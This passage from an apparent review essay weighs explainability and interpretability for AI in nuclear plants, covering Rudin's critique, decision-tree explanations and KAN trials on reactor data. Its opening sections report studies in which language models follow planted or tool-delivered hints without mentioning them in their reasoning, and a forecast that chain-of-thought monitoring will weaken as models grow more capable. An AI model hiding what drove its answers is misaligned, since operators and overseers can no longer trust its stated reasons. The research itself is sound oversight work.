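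Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and another to unauthorised access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs with a written hint.

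The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relationship to model size. A different method of classifying the same passages gave 82.6% overall, so the figure depends considerably on who or what judges the passages. An earlier study reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and thinks that more explicit hints and a looser standard of acknowledgement explain part of the difference.

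Acknowledgement was lowest, at 35.5%, for the hint about an earlier conversation. That hint changed only about 11% of answers, compared with 54% for the stolen answer key. Some switches to the hinted answer probably happened by chance, and these would make up a larger share of all switches when a hint has little influence. Young's method counts them as unfaithful, so the 35.5% may be too low.

The difference between the reasoning and the final answer may matter more to an operator. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a plant that displays or logs only the answer discards most of the evidence about why the model gave it.

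The problem seems rarer without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", asking each question separately. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate was as high as 13% for some commercial models but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. This test detects only reasons that lead to a contradiction, so it misses many other ways a stated reason could be wrong.

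An assistant in a plant would get much of its information from software tools that fetch sensor readings or documents. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) compared cues in a user's message with cues in a tool's output. All 15 models mentioned the cue less often when it came from a tool, and they were 3 to 21 percentage points more likely to follow it without mentioning it. A misleading note in a maintenance record could therefore affect the assistant's advice without appearing in the reasons it gives.

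A model's stated reasons are more trustworthy for some tasks than others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, and that a model sometimes keeps producing reasoning long after its answer is fixed. A model would need its reasoning for a long calculation, but its answer to a familiar question about a procedure may well be fixed early. Newer models may need written reasoning less. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a report from OpenAI, found that better base models can do more without it, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

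### An assistant for a boiling-water reactor

Lee tried to find out how a language model stores what it has learned about reactors. Lee started with Gemma-3-1b-it, a small general-purpose model, and had another language model write 1,304 questions and answers from technical documents on boiling-water reactors. Lee trained Gemma further on 80% of them and kept the rest for testing.

Lee then compared average activations in the last block of neurons before and after this training, and picked the six units that had changed most, five of which had become more active and one less. To test these units, Lee set their values to zero while the model answered the test questions. Lee scored the answers with BLEU, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

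| Model | Average BLEU score |
|---|---|
| Before training on reactor documents | 0.027 |
| After training | 0.150 |
| After training, all six units silenced | 0.139 |

The drop from 0.150 to 0.139 was statistically significant, but it is only about 9% of what the training had added. The other 91% must depend on parts of the model that Lee did not silence. Lee also reports no comparison with six units chosen at random, so some of the 9% might come from disturbing the last block rather than from silencing those six units in particular. BLEU does not measure whether an answer is true, as Lee acknowledges. Training cut the average answer from 71 words to 23, and part of the higher score may reflect answers becoming more like the references in length and style.

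Silencing the six units made some answers worse in ways an operator would notice. The trained model's answer about a station blackout included the facts that steam-driven systems take over maintaining the water level and that they need battery power for control. With the units silenced, the answer included only that power is lost and the reactor will shut down. Lee also assigns roles to single units, such as "procedural logic" for number 176, because silencing it spoiled an answer about when to switch from emergency procedures to the guidelines for severe accidents. But silencing that unit alone had no statistically significant effect on the score, so the label is based on a few examples.

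Lee suggests that a dashboard could show operators which of these circuits are active when the assistant makes a recommendation. This would probably be of little use to an operator, since unit 176 could be just as active for bad advice as for good. A developer could use it more readily, for instance to check whether later training had disturbed a circuit identified as important in earlier tests.

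For an assistant like this one, current methods partly meet the demand to know why. The chain of thought often includes what influenced an answer, but readers can't tell from it when an influence is missing, and omissions are more common when the influence comes from a tool. An operator can check the advice against the procedure it cites. A match is a good reason to accept the advice, but it doesn't show why the model gave it. Current methods fall much further short of the demand to know how. Engineers can test what some parts of the model do, but in Lee's case those parts accounted for only about a tenth of the measured improvement.

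## The argument for requiring both, and the case against it

A strict rule that safety-critical AI must be both explainable and interpretable would exclude assistants like Lee's, because nobody can follow how a large language model computes its answers. A rule with that consequence needs a good argument, but Panczyk and colleagues argue for it only briefly, saying that a model can be wrong and that people have to trust a model before they can trust its output.

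A fuller argument for requiring both is that a responsible engineer needs to know why a model raised an alarm in order to respond to it, and how the model works in order to predict what it will do with unfamiliar readings. A post-hoc explanation does not show how the model works, since two models with the same attributions can behave differently when one reading changes. A readable model can still leave its users unsure why it raised a particular alarm. The two are also more reliable together, because people can check an explanation against a readable model and use explanation methods to find what the model's formula does not make obvious.

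Some critics of this argument think a readable model makes post-hoc explanations unnecessary, while others think good explanations are enough without a readable model.

### Readable models without post-hoc explanations

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued for abandoning post-hoc explanation where the stakes are high. Rudin's main objection is that "explanations must be wrong". If an explanation matched the black box everywhere, it would be the same function, and the plant could use it instead of the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users who can't tell which cases those are have little reason to trust the explanation or the model.

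Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs can be wrong about how the model produced them. In one of Rudin's examples, a model uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a person released from prison will be arrested again. Both inputs are correlated with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race. Anyone who took that rule as an explanation would wrongly believe that the first model used race.

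The claim that explanations must be wrong applies only to an explanation that could replace the whole model. A narrower explanation can leave a lot out without being false. In the pump model f = 2T + 3V + 4TV, the alarm sounds exactly when the pump vibrates. "The alarm sounded because the pump is vibrating" is therefore true of every alarm, although it is shorter than the formula and doesn't give the score. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, make a similar point about counterfactuals, which are truthful about the model's behaviour in the case they describe even though a separate method usually generates them. However, an engineer who has only a black box may be unable to tell an incomplete explanation from a false one.

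Rudin's other objections are more practical. One is that some explanations leave out too much to be useful. For example, maps of the important pixels in a photograph of a husky looked essentially the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

Another problem with a black box is that users can't easily combine its output with information it lacks. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it properly. A plant operator who knew that someone had knocked the vibration sensor an hour ago would have similar trouble adjusting a black box's output.

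Complicated models also make mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, so if people mistype 1% of them, well over half of the forms will contain an error. When a black box with an explanation goes wrong, its developers have to troubleshoot both the black box and the model that explains it.

One of Rudin's own examples suggests that explanations are still worth having. A neural network for chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" on the images, which identified the type of X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem. An explanation can evidently reveal a serious fault even if it cannot show that a model is free of them.

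Rudin's case would be much weaker if readable models were usually less accurate. How much accuracy Kolmogorov-Arnold networks lost by being readable varied by dataset. Rudin denies that there is a general trade-off when the data consist of meaningful, structured inputs, and gives an example from engineering. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from trouble tickets, manhole inspections and cable accounting records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results mattered more, because it led the team to correct the data and abandon false assumptions. The most accurate models they found were simple ones with meaningful inputs. This is Rudin's own account and gives no figure for the improvement, but it describes a benefit that a comparison on a fixed dataset would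 miss.

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that good simple models exist. Because data are finite, many different models can fit them about equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set, and argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. The argument doesn't show how to find the simple model, and Rudin admits that the search can be very hard. But when several models fit equally well, as 9V and 4T + 5V do if heat and vibration always occur together, one has to be chosen, and an engineer who can read them could do so on physical grounds. If the plant trained a black box instead, the choice would happen during training, where nobody would see it.

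### Accurate black boxes with good explanations

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a model does. They point out that human experts' explanations often don't match the process that led to their judgements either, yet people still rely on experts. An approximate explanation can help a doctor predict how a model's output would change with different inputs and decide when to overrule the model. In one study they cite, radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when it highlighted the relevant parts of the image.

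The comparison with human experts is less persuasive in engineering than in medicine. Engineers are accountable for the designs they seal, and a colleague can ask to see the calculations. An explanation that only roughly matched the calculations would be a poor basis for a design review.

Hatherley and colleagues think the black-box problem is several problems, including whether a doctor is justified in accepting an output, whether anyone can detect bias, and how to resolve a disagreement between doctor and model. They don't claim that post-hoc explanations alone are enough, and would add two things that don't require a readable model: "institutional explanations" of how the developers designed the system and why anyone should trust them, and information about the system's training data, reliability and known weaknesses.

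Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how much of a black box an explanation conveys. They reasoned that if an explanation really describes a model, someone should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For SHAP, they grouped the training records by the value of each input and averaged the attributions in each group to get a curve for that input. They then added the curves to predict new cases. They repeated this for other explanation methods, with four kinds of black box and 13 real datasets. The scores in the table are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means every positive case ranks above every negative one.

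| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes | 0.917 |
| Readable additive model | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results are evidence somewhat against Rudin's position, though they don't consider the question settled. The black-box models were the most accurate, and their SHAP explanations conveyed nearly as much about the task as the readable model did.

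The same figures can support Rudin. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black boxes' remaining advantage to joint effects between inputs, which a sum of separate curves can't convey. If they are right, a plant that chose a black box for its extra accuracy would get an explanation covering roughly what the readable model would have shown, but not the joint effects that made the black box more accurate. In the pump model f, the explanation would leave out the term 4TV. A readable model with a few terms for pairs of inputs might also have closed some of the accuracy gap, but the comparison did not include one.

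Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge another limit of the test. It measures whether an explanation contains the information, but not whether an operator can use it. An explanation that spread its information over forty inputs could score highly and be useless to a person.

### Whether each half repairs the other

Leblanc thinks both sides are wrong to treat explanations and readable models as substitutes. In Leblanc's view, each has serious defects, and using both reduces most of them.

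| Defect | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| **Explanations** | |
| Users have to take them on trust | Users check them against the readable model |
| They simplify the model, so they are wrong somewhere | A simpler model needs less simplification |
| The recipient may misunderstand what the explainer meant | Both people can refer to the model itself |
| They raise further questions | The model answers some of those questions |
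| **Readable models** | |
| They do not display everything about themselves | Explanation methods compute input importance, counterfactuals and other facts |
| People disagree about how readable they are | Computed results give people a shared view |
| They can be harder to train | Attributions help developers choose which inputs to drop |
| Being readable does not make them fair or reliable | Explanation methods provide relevant statistics |

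The more convincing examples are those in which an interpretable model corrects an explanation. For the model 9V, one way of calculating SHAP values gave temperature half the credit. An engineer who has the formula can see that it doesn't include temperature, and will know that the attribution isn't evidence that the model uses it. With a black box, as Leblanc notes, the engineer could only compare one explanation with another.

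Simpler models also make explanations easier to compute. With three on/off readings, there are only eight combinations of known and unknown inputs, so a computer can calculate the SHAP values without sampling. Leblanc cites evidence that different methods for ranking inputs give more similar results when a model has fewer inputs. But even for a simple model, the results can still differ depending on the baseline someone chooses.

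The argument that a readable model also needs explanations is weaker. Leblanc uses Anscombe's quartet to show that a readable model doesn't contain everything worth knowing. The quartet is four small datasets that look completely different when plotted but give almost the same regression line, so nobody could tell from the line which dataset produced it. But SHAP values calculated from the line would also be almost the same for all four, and the obvious remedy is to plot the data.

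Leblanc also expects explanations to replace personal opinions about a readable model with an objective view, which is optimistic because explanation methods often disagree. Using attributions to drop inputs could also lead the pump's developers to remove coolant level, which gets a low score if it hardly varied in training but matters a great deal in a leak.

Leblanc is right that a readable model is clear but not guaranteed to be reliable. An engineer can see from a formula whether it uses coolant level, but needs to test it on leaks to find out how often it will miss one. An explanation of the model's outputs would be a poor substitute for that test. Leblanc's argument is also untested, and the paper ends by calling for experiments. So far, there is a good case for adding a readable model to an explanation, but a weaker one for adding an explanation to a readable model.

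### A readable tree that still needs explaining

Research on how people understand readable models gives better support for adding explanations. Sokol and Vogt argue that transparency, meaning that people can inspect and understand a model's parts, is necessary but not sufficient for comprehension. A person or an algorithm still has to reason about those parts to reach a useful conclusion. A model's size and obscure inputs can make this hard, and even simple diagrams can mislead. In a study they cite, people shown a decision tree and asked to name its most important input tended to pick the one at the top, which is not necessarily correct.

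According to Sokol and Vogt, an algorithm can explain a readable model, such as a decision tree, without a second model. For example, it can compare two neighbouring leaves to find a change to the input that would alter the output. They regard such explanations as guaranteed to be truthful because they come from the model itself.

Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, go further and reject the division between inherently interpretable models and models that need explaining. They argue that every explanation combines evidence from the model with a person's interpretation of it. This applies to a linear regression too, where a person can misinterpret exact evidence. For example, if a pump's risk score rises by 0.1 for each degree of temperature and by 3 for each millimetre per second of vibration, and temperature normally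 varies by 50 degrees and vibration by one millimetre per second, then temperature moves the score by 5 and vibration by only 3. A reader who compared only the coefficients might wrongly conclude that vibration matters thirty times as much as temperature.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, put the problem in precise terms. Let κ be a model that sorts records into classes, and let v be one record. A set X of inputs is a correct explanation of the output κ(v) if fixing those inputs at their values in v guarantees the output, whatever values the other inputs take:

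for every record x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

The explanation is irreducible if removing any input from X would break the guarantee. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give "comprehensible" another, demanding meaning. They call a model comprehensible if a person can find a correct and irreducible explanation by inspecting the model, without a computer.

A small decision tree for the coolant pump shows how a model can fail this test. The tree checks whether vibration is high, then whether temperature is high. If vibration is high and temperature is normal, it also checks whether coolant is low. The alarm sounds if temperature is high, or if vibration is high and coolant is low.

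| Path through the tree | Output | Enough to guarantee the output |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration normal, temperature normal | No alarm | Vibration normal, temperature normal |
| Vibration normal, temperature high | Alarm | Temperature high |
| Vibration high, temperature high | Alarm | Temperature high |
| Vibration high, temperature normal, coolant low | Alarm | Vibration high, coolant low |
| Vibration high, temperature normal, coolant normal | No alarm | Temperature normal, coolant normal |

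When vibration and temperature are both high, the path contains both conditions, but high temperature alone guarantees the alarm. A technician who took the path as the explanation might stop the vibration and wrongly expect the alarm to stop. Every path to an alarm contains one unnecessary condition. On one path that condition is normal vibration, which is an odd reason for an alarm.

Reordering the questions helps, but no tree for this rule avoids the problem completely. If the first question were about temperature, a hot pump would reach its alarm in one step. A pump with high vibration and low coolant would still reach its alarm through "temperature normal", which is irrelevant.

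An output can also have more than one irreducible explanation. If all three readings are bad, high temperature alone guarantees the alarm, and so do high vibration and low coolant together. An operator who saw only the temperature explanation would cool the pump and find the alarm still sounding. To stop it, the operator also has to stop the vibration or restore the coolant. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite a general proof that every minimal change that could alter an output includes at least one input from each irreducible explanation.

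They also measured how much of a typical hand-read explanation is unnecessary. For a tree, they took all the inputs on the path, and a program then removed as many as it could without losing the guarantee; redundancy is the share removed. They tested trees from two programs, IAI and ITI, and decision lists, which are sequences of if-then rules where the first matching rule applies. On the worst datasets, average redundancy reached about 60% for the IAI trees, although these were only six or eight levels deep, and about 50% for the lists. The ITI trees had even more redundancy. On many datasets, at least some explanations had none.

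Such averages depend heavily on which records a dataset contains. Readings from a healthy pump would nearly always follow the one path in the pump tree that has no unnecessary conditions, so the pump's average redundancy over a year might be close to zero even though every alarm came with an irrelevant condition.

Redundancy can be much greater in larger trees. In a published tree for diagnosing heart disease, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev found a path with 19 conditions, of which at least ten were unnecessary. In a decision list, the rule that applies may not even be a correct explanation, because an earlier rule could apply instead if other inputs changed. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also proved that finding out whether any change of inputs would alter a list's output is NP-complete, a class of hard search problems. An operator could not realistically do this by hand for a long list.

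Marques-Silva and Ignatiev assumed, without testing any readers, that a person would give the whole path as the explanation. An engineer who spent a few minutes with the pump tree would probably give a shorter one, but few people would manage that with 19 conditions. Their definition also treats every combination of readings as possible. If low coolant always overheated the pump, low coolant alone would guarantee the alarm, but it would not count as sufficient under the definition unless someone added that physical constraint. The shortest explanation also may not be the most useful. A technician would want to know about high vibration even when it made no difference to the alarm, because it could mean a worn bearing.

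Despite these problems, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev see good reasons to use trees and lists in high-risk work. One is that a computer can explain them exactly. Each check took a small fraction of a second on a laptop.

These explanations are also a counterexample to Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong, since they are logically correct and much shorter than the model. Rudin proposes something similar in an appendix. A lender could write its model as a list of conditions, each sufficient for refusing a loan, and show an applicant only one that applied. The explanation would stay short even if the model had hundreds of conditions. Written this way, the pump rule is "temperature high, or vibration high and coolant low", which gives a short reason for every alarm. It is less convenient for explaining why there was no alarm, because the reader has to check that every condition fails. Rudin's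 objection is therefore to a second model that imitates the first, not to a short, exact reason taken from a readable model.

### How strong a demand the arguments support

The requirement for both explainability and interpretability could apply to every model, or it could become stricter as the risk rises. A weaker version would give each user whichever of the two their task needs.

Requiring both explainability and interpretability of every model goes too far. Panczyk and colleagues themselves accept blind trust when little is at stake. Rudin suggests banning black-box models only for certain high-stakes decisions, and only when an interpretable model performs equally well, because a broader rule could discourage companies from building useful systems.

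A universal rule would also exclude most models that work with images. Rudin's answer is a type of network that identifies a bird, for example, by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of its training photographs, and is about as accurate as an ordinary network. But it makes this comparison in a layer added to the end of a deep network. A person can see which parts matched but can't easily follow how the earlier layers turned pixels into the features being compared, so the network would fail Panczyk and colleagues' test of interpretability.

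The arguments support requiring both in high-stakes uses when a readable model performs about as well as the best black box. The plant then gives up little accuracy, and for a tree or a list it can get exact explanations with almost no extra effort. When the black box is clearly more accurate, the arguments don't settle whether to require both. A fault that a readable model misses can do as much damage as one that goes unnoticed because nobody understood the black box. Rudin's milder proposal would help here by making anyone who introduces a black box report how accurate the readable alternatives are. A certifier could then ask which cases make up the difference, since an extra 0.017 of AUC might come entirely from harmless cases or from the rare faults that matter most.

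The approach with the firmest support is to give each user what their task needs. Sokol and Vogt recommend asking "Explainable to whom and in what situation?" before choosing a method. If a model only decides the order in which inspectors visit pumps, and they will inspect every pump that week anyway, perhaps nobody needs explainability or interpretability. A reactor alarm is different because an operator has to act on it, a developer has to predict how it will behave with unfamiliar readings, and a certifier has to approve it. Unless testing can replace understanding, as some engineers believe, the plant will need both properties in the same model, even if no single person does. With the pump tree, the plant could give the developer and the certifier the whole tree, and tell the operator that the temperature is high.

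## Trials on nuclear and aircraft-engine data

Panczyk and colleagues used eight sets of nuclear data to test whether one model can be both explainable and interpretable without losing too much accuracy. For each set, they trained a KAN, converted it into formulas, and compared it with a feedforward network, an ordinary neural network in which signals pass only from inputs to outputs. They then ran SHAP on both. They concluded that the two were about equally accurate, that the formulas were perfectly interpretable, and that the KAN had learned real physical relations while the feedforward network had only statistical accuracy. The first conclusion mostly holds up, but the other two are much weaker, and the published formulas help to show why.

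### Eight datasets

Only the critical heat flux data come entirely from experiments. The heat conduction data come from a numerical calculation of the temperature at the centre of a fuel rod, and the rest come wholly or partly from simulations. The fuel data cover 400 simulated power increases and include gas release and temperatures. The light-water reactor data describe how unevenly a small core produces its power. The models predict the neutron flux in each quarter of the microreactor's core from the angles of eight control drums. They also predict the power in 22 fuel elements of a research reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from the positions of six control blades. One of the last two sets covers an accident in which a reactor ejects a control rod, and the other covers how well a fuel assembly sustains a chain reaction.

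The table gives R², averaged over the outputs.

| Data | Inputs | Outputs | KAN with splines | KAN as formulas | Feedforward network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical heat flux | 6 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Fuel performance | 13 | 4 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.982 |
| Light-water reactor | 9 | 5 | 0.960 | 0.906 | 0.878 |
| Heat conduction | 7 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.953 |
| Microreactor | 8 | 4 | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.976 |
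| Research reactor power | 6 | 22 | 0.747 | 0.736 | Not given |
| Rod ejection | 4 | 4 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| Chain reaction | 8 | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |

The KAN scores come from the tuning runs. When Panczyk and colleagues rebuilt the networks with the same settings and random seed, the scores shifted slightly, for example from 0.998 to 0.996 for the heat conduction formula.

For each dataset, a search program tried up to 200 combinations of settings such as the number of layers and the strength of the penalties. Its scoring favoured the formulas, giving their R² a weight of 0.8 and the R² of the splines a weight of 0.2. The feedforward networks used settings from an earlier study. For critical heat flux, those settings match the ones in *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Prediction*, an example from the Michigan group's software library, pyMAISE. The settings in that example came from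 a search of only 50 candidates, using 2,000 synthetic samples made by adding noise to real measurements.

Panczyk and colleagues describe using 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing, with no separate data for choosing the settings. If they used the test data to choose the settings, the KAN scores are probably somewhat too high.

### Errors that R² hides

The readable formulas had a higher average R² than the feedforward network on six of the eight datasets, but R² can obscure differences that matter to an engineer.

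For critical heat flux, the feedforward network's average error was 1.5%, against 7.1% for the formula. An engineer setting a safety margin would care a good deal about that difference. Panczyk and colleagues describe the network as only slightly better, by 0.009 in R². But R² compares the errors with the spread of the data, and critical heat flux varies so widely that even a fairly large error leaves R² close to 1.

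On the light-water reactor data, the formulas have the higher average score, but the feedforward network was better on four of the five outputs. The formulas' average is higher because of the fifth output, a measure of how unevenly power is spread across the core, where the formula scored 0.780 and the network 0.472. Even on that output, the network's average absolute error was slightly smaller (0.0134 against 0.0146), so its low score must come from a few large errors. On two other measures of peak power, the formulas were off by about 8% on average and the network by 2.6%.

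Converting the splines to formulas usually reduced accuracy only slightly. Panczyk and colleagues conclude that the formulas keep the splines' accuracy, but the light-water reactor is an exception, with the share of unexplained variation rising from 4.0% to 9.4%. For heat conduction, the conversion improved the score, perhaps because the splines were flexible enough to fit quirks of the training data.

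The KAN did worst on the research reactor, where the feedforward network was much more accurate. Splitting the 22 outputs into three groups by region of the core brought the KAN's accuracy close to the feedforward network's in two of them. In the third, the KAN's errors on the four outputs reported were still 2 to 6.5 times as large as the network's, although the largest average error was only a quarter of one percent. Panczyk and colleagues suspect that KANs are weaker when a problem has many outputs.

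### What the formulas reveal

Any formula counts as perfectly interpretable under the reproduction test. The formula for critical heat flux has fewer than 40 fitted constants, so a person could work through it in an afternoon, while the feedforward network in pyMAISE has 71,014 adjustable parameters.

Understanding the formula is harder. It adds a fifth power, a fourth power and an absolute value, which contain tangents, logarithms, arcsines and hyperbolic functions. Its inputs are rescaled from 0 to 1, so the reader can't check its units directly. Panczyk and colleagues set the conversion to favour accuracy over simplicity as strongly as the software allowed. They concede that the result is less interpretable than the W-3 correlation, a standard equation for one form of critical heat flux. One light-water reactor formula is so long that they had to define seven intermediate terms to fit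 it on the page.

They ask whether such an equation is still interpretable and answer "technically, yes", while accepting that there must be an upper limit to length. They also say that engineers often regard the simulation code behind those data as a black box because it is complex, even though it solves known equations. If complexity can make code a black box, it can do the same to a formula, and the reproduction test cannot determine at what point that happens.

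Long formulas are still useful because an engineer can find faults in them without running tests. The critical heat flux formula contains the inverse hyperbolic tangent of 1.956P − 0.9857, where P is the rescaled pressure. This function is undefined once its input reaches 1, so the formula breaks down when the pressure exceeds the training maximum by only about 1.5% of the training range. A feedforward network would still give an answer there, possibly a bad one, with no indication that the pressure had crossed a boundary.

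The heat conduction formula, which Panczyk and colleagues offer as their best example of interpretability, has a worse fault. It includes a sign function, which switches from −1 to +1 as the rod's rate of heat generation passes a point just above the middle of its range. The formula multiplies the sign by 0.1707, so the predicted temperature jumps there by about a third of its range in the training data. The equations that generated the data have no such jump. Since the formula still scored 0.996, either very few test cases were close to that point or the printed formula differs from the one the team tested.

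The same formula uses only four of the seven inputs, which Panczyk and colleagues count as a gain in interpretability. In the equations that generated the data, the fuel radius cancels out at the centre of the rod, so omitting it is justified. The coolant's heat capacity appears only multiplied by its flow rate, so doubling either has the same effect, yet the formula keeps the flow rate and drops the heat capacity. It also drops the inlet temperature, which adds directly to the coolant temperature along the rod. These inputs may have varied too little in the data to matter, but an engineer who took the formula as physics would conclude that the temperature of the incoming coolant does not affect the temperature of the fuel.

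The KAN's omissions are more convincing for the chain reaction data, where it dropped three inputs describing how neutrons scatter and still had an R² above 0.999. Nuclear physics predicts that these inputs have very little effect on the output.

### Critical heat flux

*Towards Overcoming Data Scarcity in Nuclear Energy* (2025) distinguishes two ways a fuel rod can reach the critical heat flux, the point at which boiling water stops cooling it well. In pressurised water reactors, where the coolant is mostly liquid, bubbles merge into a layer of vapour on the hot surface. In boiling water reactors, where much of the coolant is already vapour, the remaining film of liquid dries out.

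The rod then heats up quickly. Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2024) explain in *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* that this speeds up surface oxidation and can make the rod fail, so critical heat flux limits how much power a reactor may produce. They say the phenomena involved are still not well understood. Engineers mostly rely on equations fitted to particular designs, or on a lookup table that uses pressure, mass flux (coolant flow per unit area) and outlet quality. Outlet quality is roughly the fraction of the coolant that is vapour as it leaves the heated section. It can be negative, which means the water is still below its boiling point.

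The experimental data contain 24,579 points from about 60 years of tests on heated tubes, according to *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025). In *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026) report that, by one standard measure of percentage error, the lookup table is off by 36% on these data and an earlier set of machine-learning models by 12%. On the same measure, the formula of Panczyk and colleagues had an error of 12.9% and their feedforward network 2.1%.

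An error of 2.1% is suspiciously small for critical heat flux, which is poorly understood and hard to measure. The likely reason is that the compilers calculated one of the inputs, outlet quality, from the heat that the tube had put into the water, and in these data that heat is the critical heat flux itself.

The calculation is a simple heat balance. All the heat entering through the wall of the tube must leave with the water. If G is the mass flux, D the tube's diameter, L its heated length, and X the outlet quality, then

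critical heat flux = (G × D / 4L) × (heat to reach boiling + X × heat to vaporise)

Both heats are given per kilogram of water. The first depends on the inlet temperature and the pressure, and the second only on the pressure, so anyone can look them up in a table of water properties.

Suppose the mass flux is 2,000 kilograms per square metre per second, the tube is 8 millimetres wide and 2 metres long, and the outlet quality is 0.2. Each kilogram of water needs 300 kilojoules to reach boiling and another 1,500 to vaporise completely, so by the outlet it has gained 300 + 0.2 × 1,500 = 600 kilojoules. The first bracket is 2,000 × 0.008 / 8 = 2, so the heat flux is 2 × 600 = 1,200 kilowatts per square metre. This calculation doesn't model bubbles or liquid films, and it gives the heat flux in any evenly heated tube, whether or not the surface has dried out.

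Cazzola and colleagues warn that a model given outlet quality must not also get the inlet conditions used to calculate it, because it could then easily estimate the critical heat flux. They therefore leave the inlet conditions out. Panczyk and colleagues gave their models diameter, length, pressure, mass flux, inlet temperature and outlet quality, which are enough to calculate the critical heat flux from a heat balance.

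A model could use the heat balance, and the published formula lets anyone check whether this one did. The next table uses a tube 7.6 millimetres wide and 1.56 metres long, with a pressure of 10 megapascals, a mass flux of about 2,330 kilograms per square metre per second, and an inlet temperature of 181 °C. Only the outlet quality changes. The heat fluxes are in kilowatts per square metre, converted from rescaled values using the ranges that pyMAISE lists.

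| Outlet quality | KAN formula | Heat balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2,500 | 2,300 |
| 0.41 | 3,200 | 3,300 |
| 0.70 | 3,700 | 4,400 |

The levels are approximate, since the ranges in training may have been slightly different, but the direction does not depend on those ranges. The formula's prediction rises with outlet quality, as the heat balance requires, because more vapour at the outlet means that the tube must have supplied more heat. Cazzola and colleagues note that measured critical heat flux tends to fall as outlet quality rises. This also makes physical sense, since a surface dries out more easily when there is less liquid to wet it.

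The formula contains a physical relation, as Panczyk and colleagues claim, but that relation appears to be conservation of energy rather than the limit of boiling. The feedforward network's error was much smaller, so it had probably learned the same law more precisely.

This would matter in use, because before a test the engineer doesn't know what the outlet quality will be at the critical heat flux. If the engineer enters the quality measured during normal operation, a model that has learned the heat balance will return roughly the tube's current heat flux. The reactor would always seem close to its limit, and the engineer could not use the model to tell a safe state from a dangerous one.

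The heat balance would also be misleading in a real reactor core, where coolant flows between bundles of rods. *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (2026), which applies models trained on tubes to rod bundles, excludes models based on inlet conditions because they depend heavily on a relation between inlet and outlet that is specific to tubes.

### What the rankings show about physics

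Panczyk and colleagues base their claim about physics mainly on SHAP. They averaged the absolute value of each input's contribution across the test cases. For critical heat flux, inlet temperature ranked first for the KAN, with pressure and outlet quality both scoring nearly 0.06. Mass flux ranked first for the feedforward network, where outlet quality scored about 0.0275 and pressure about 0.01.

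Pressure affects boiling and is linked to outlet quality and inlet temperature, so the researchers take the KAN's more even scores as a sign that it captured the physics. They argue that the feedforward network's low score for pressure, taken at face value, would imply that safety calculations hardly differ between pressurised and boiling water reactors.

The ranking that Panczyk and colleagues treat as a failure of physics might come from the model that had learned the heat balance better. Pressure enters the heat balance only through the properties of water. Higher pressure increases the heat needed to reach boiling and reduces the heat needed to vaporise the water, so the two effects partly cancel when the outlet quality is positive. Mass flux multiplies both amounts of heat, so a model that had learned the heat balance very well could reasonably rank mass flux first and pressure low.

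A SHAP ranking isn't enough to choose between these readings. It doesn't show the form of a model's response to an input, and an average of absolute SHAP values omits the direction of the response, which was the clue here. Importance spread over several linked inputs is also weak evidence of understanding, because SHAP can assign importance to a correlated input that the model doesn't use.

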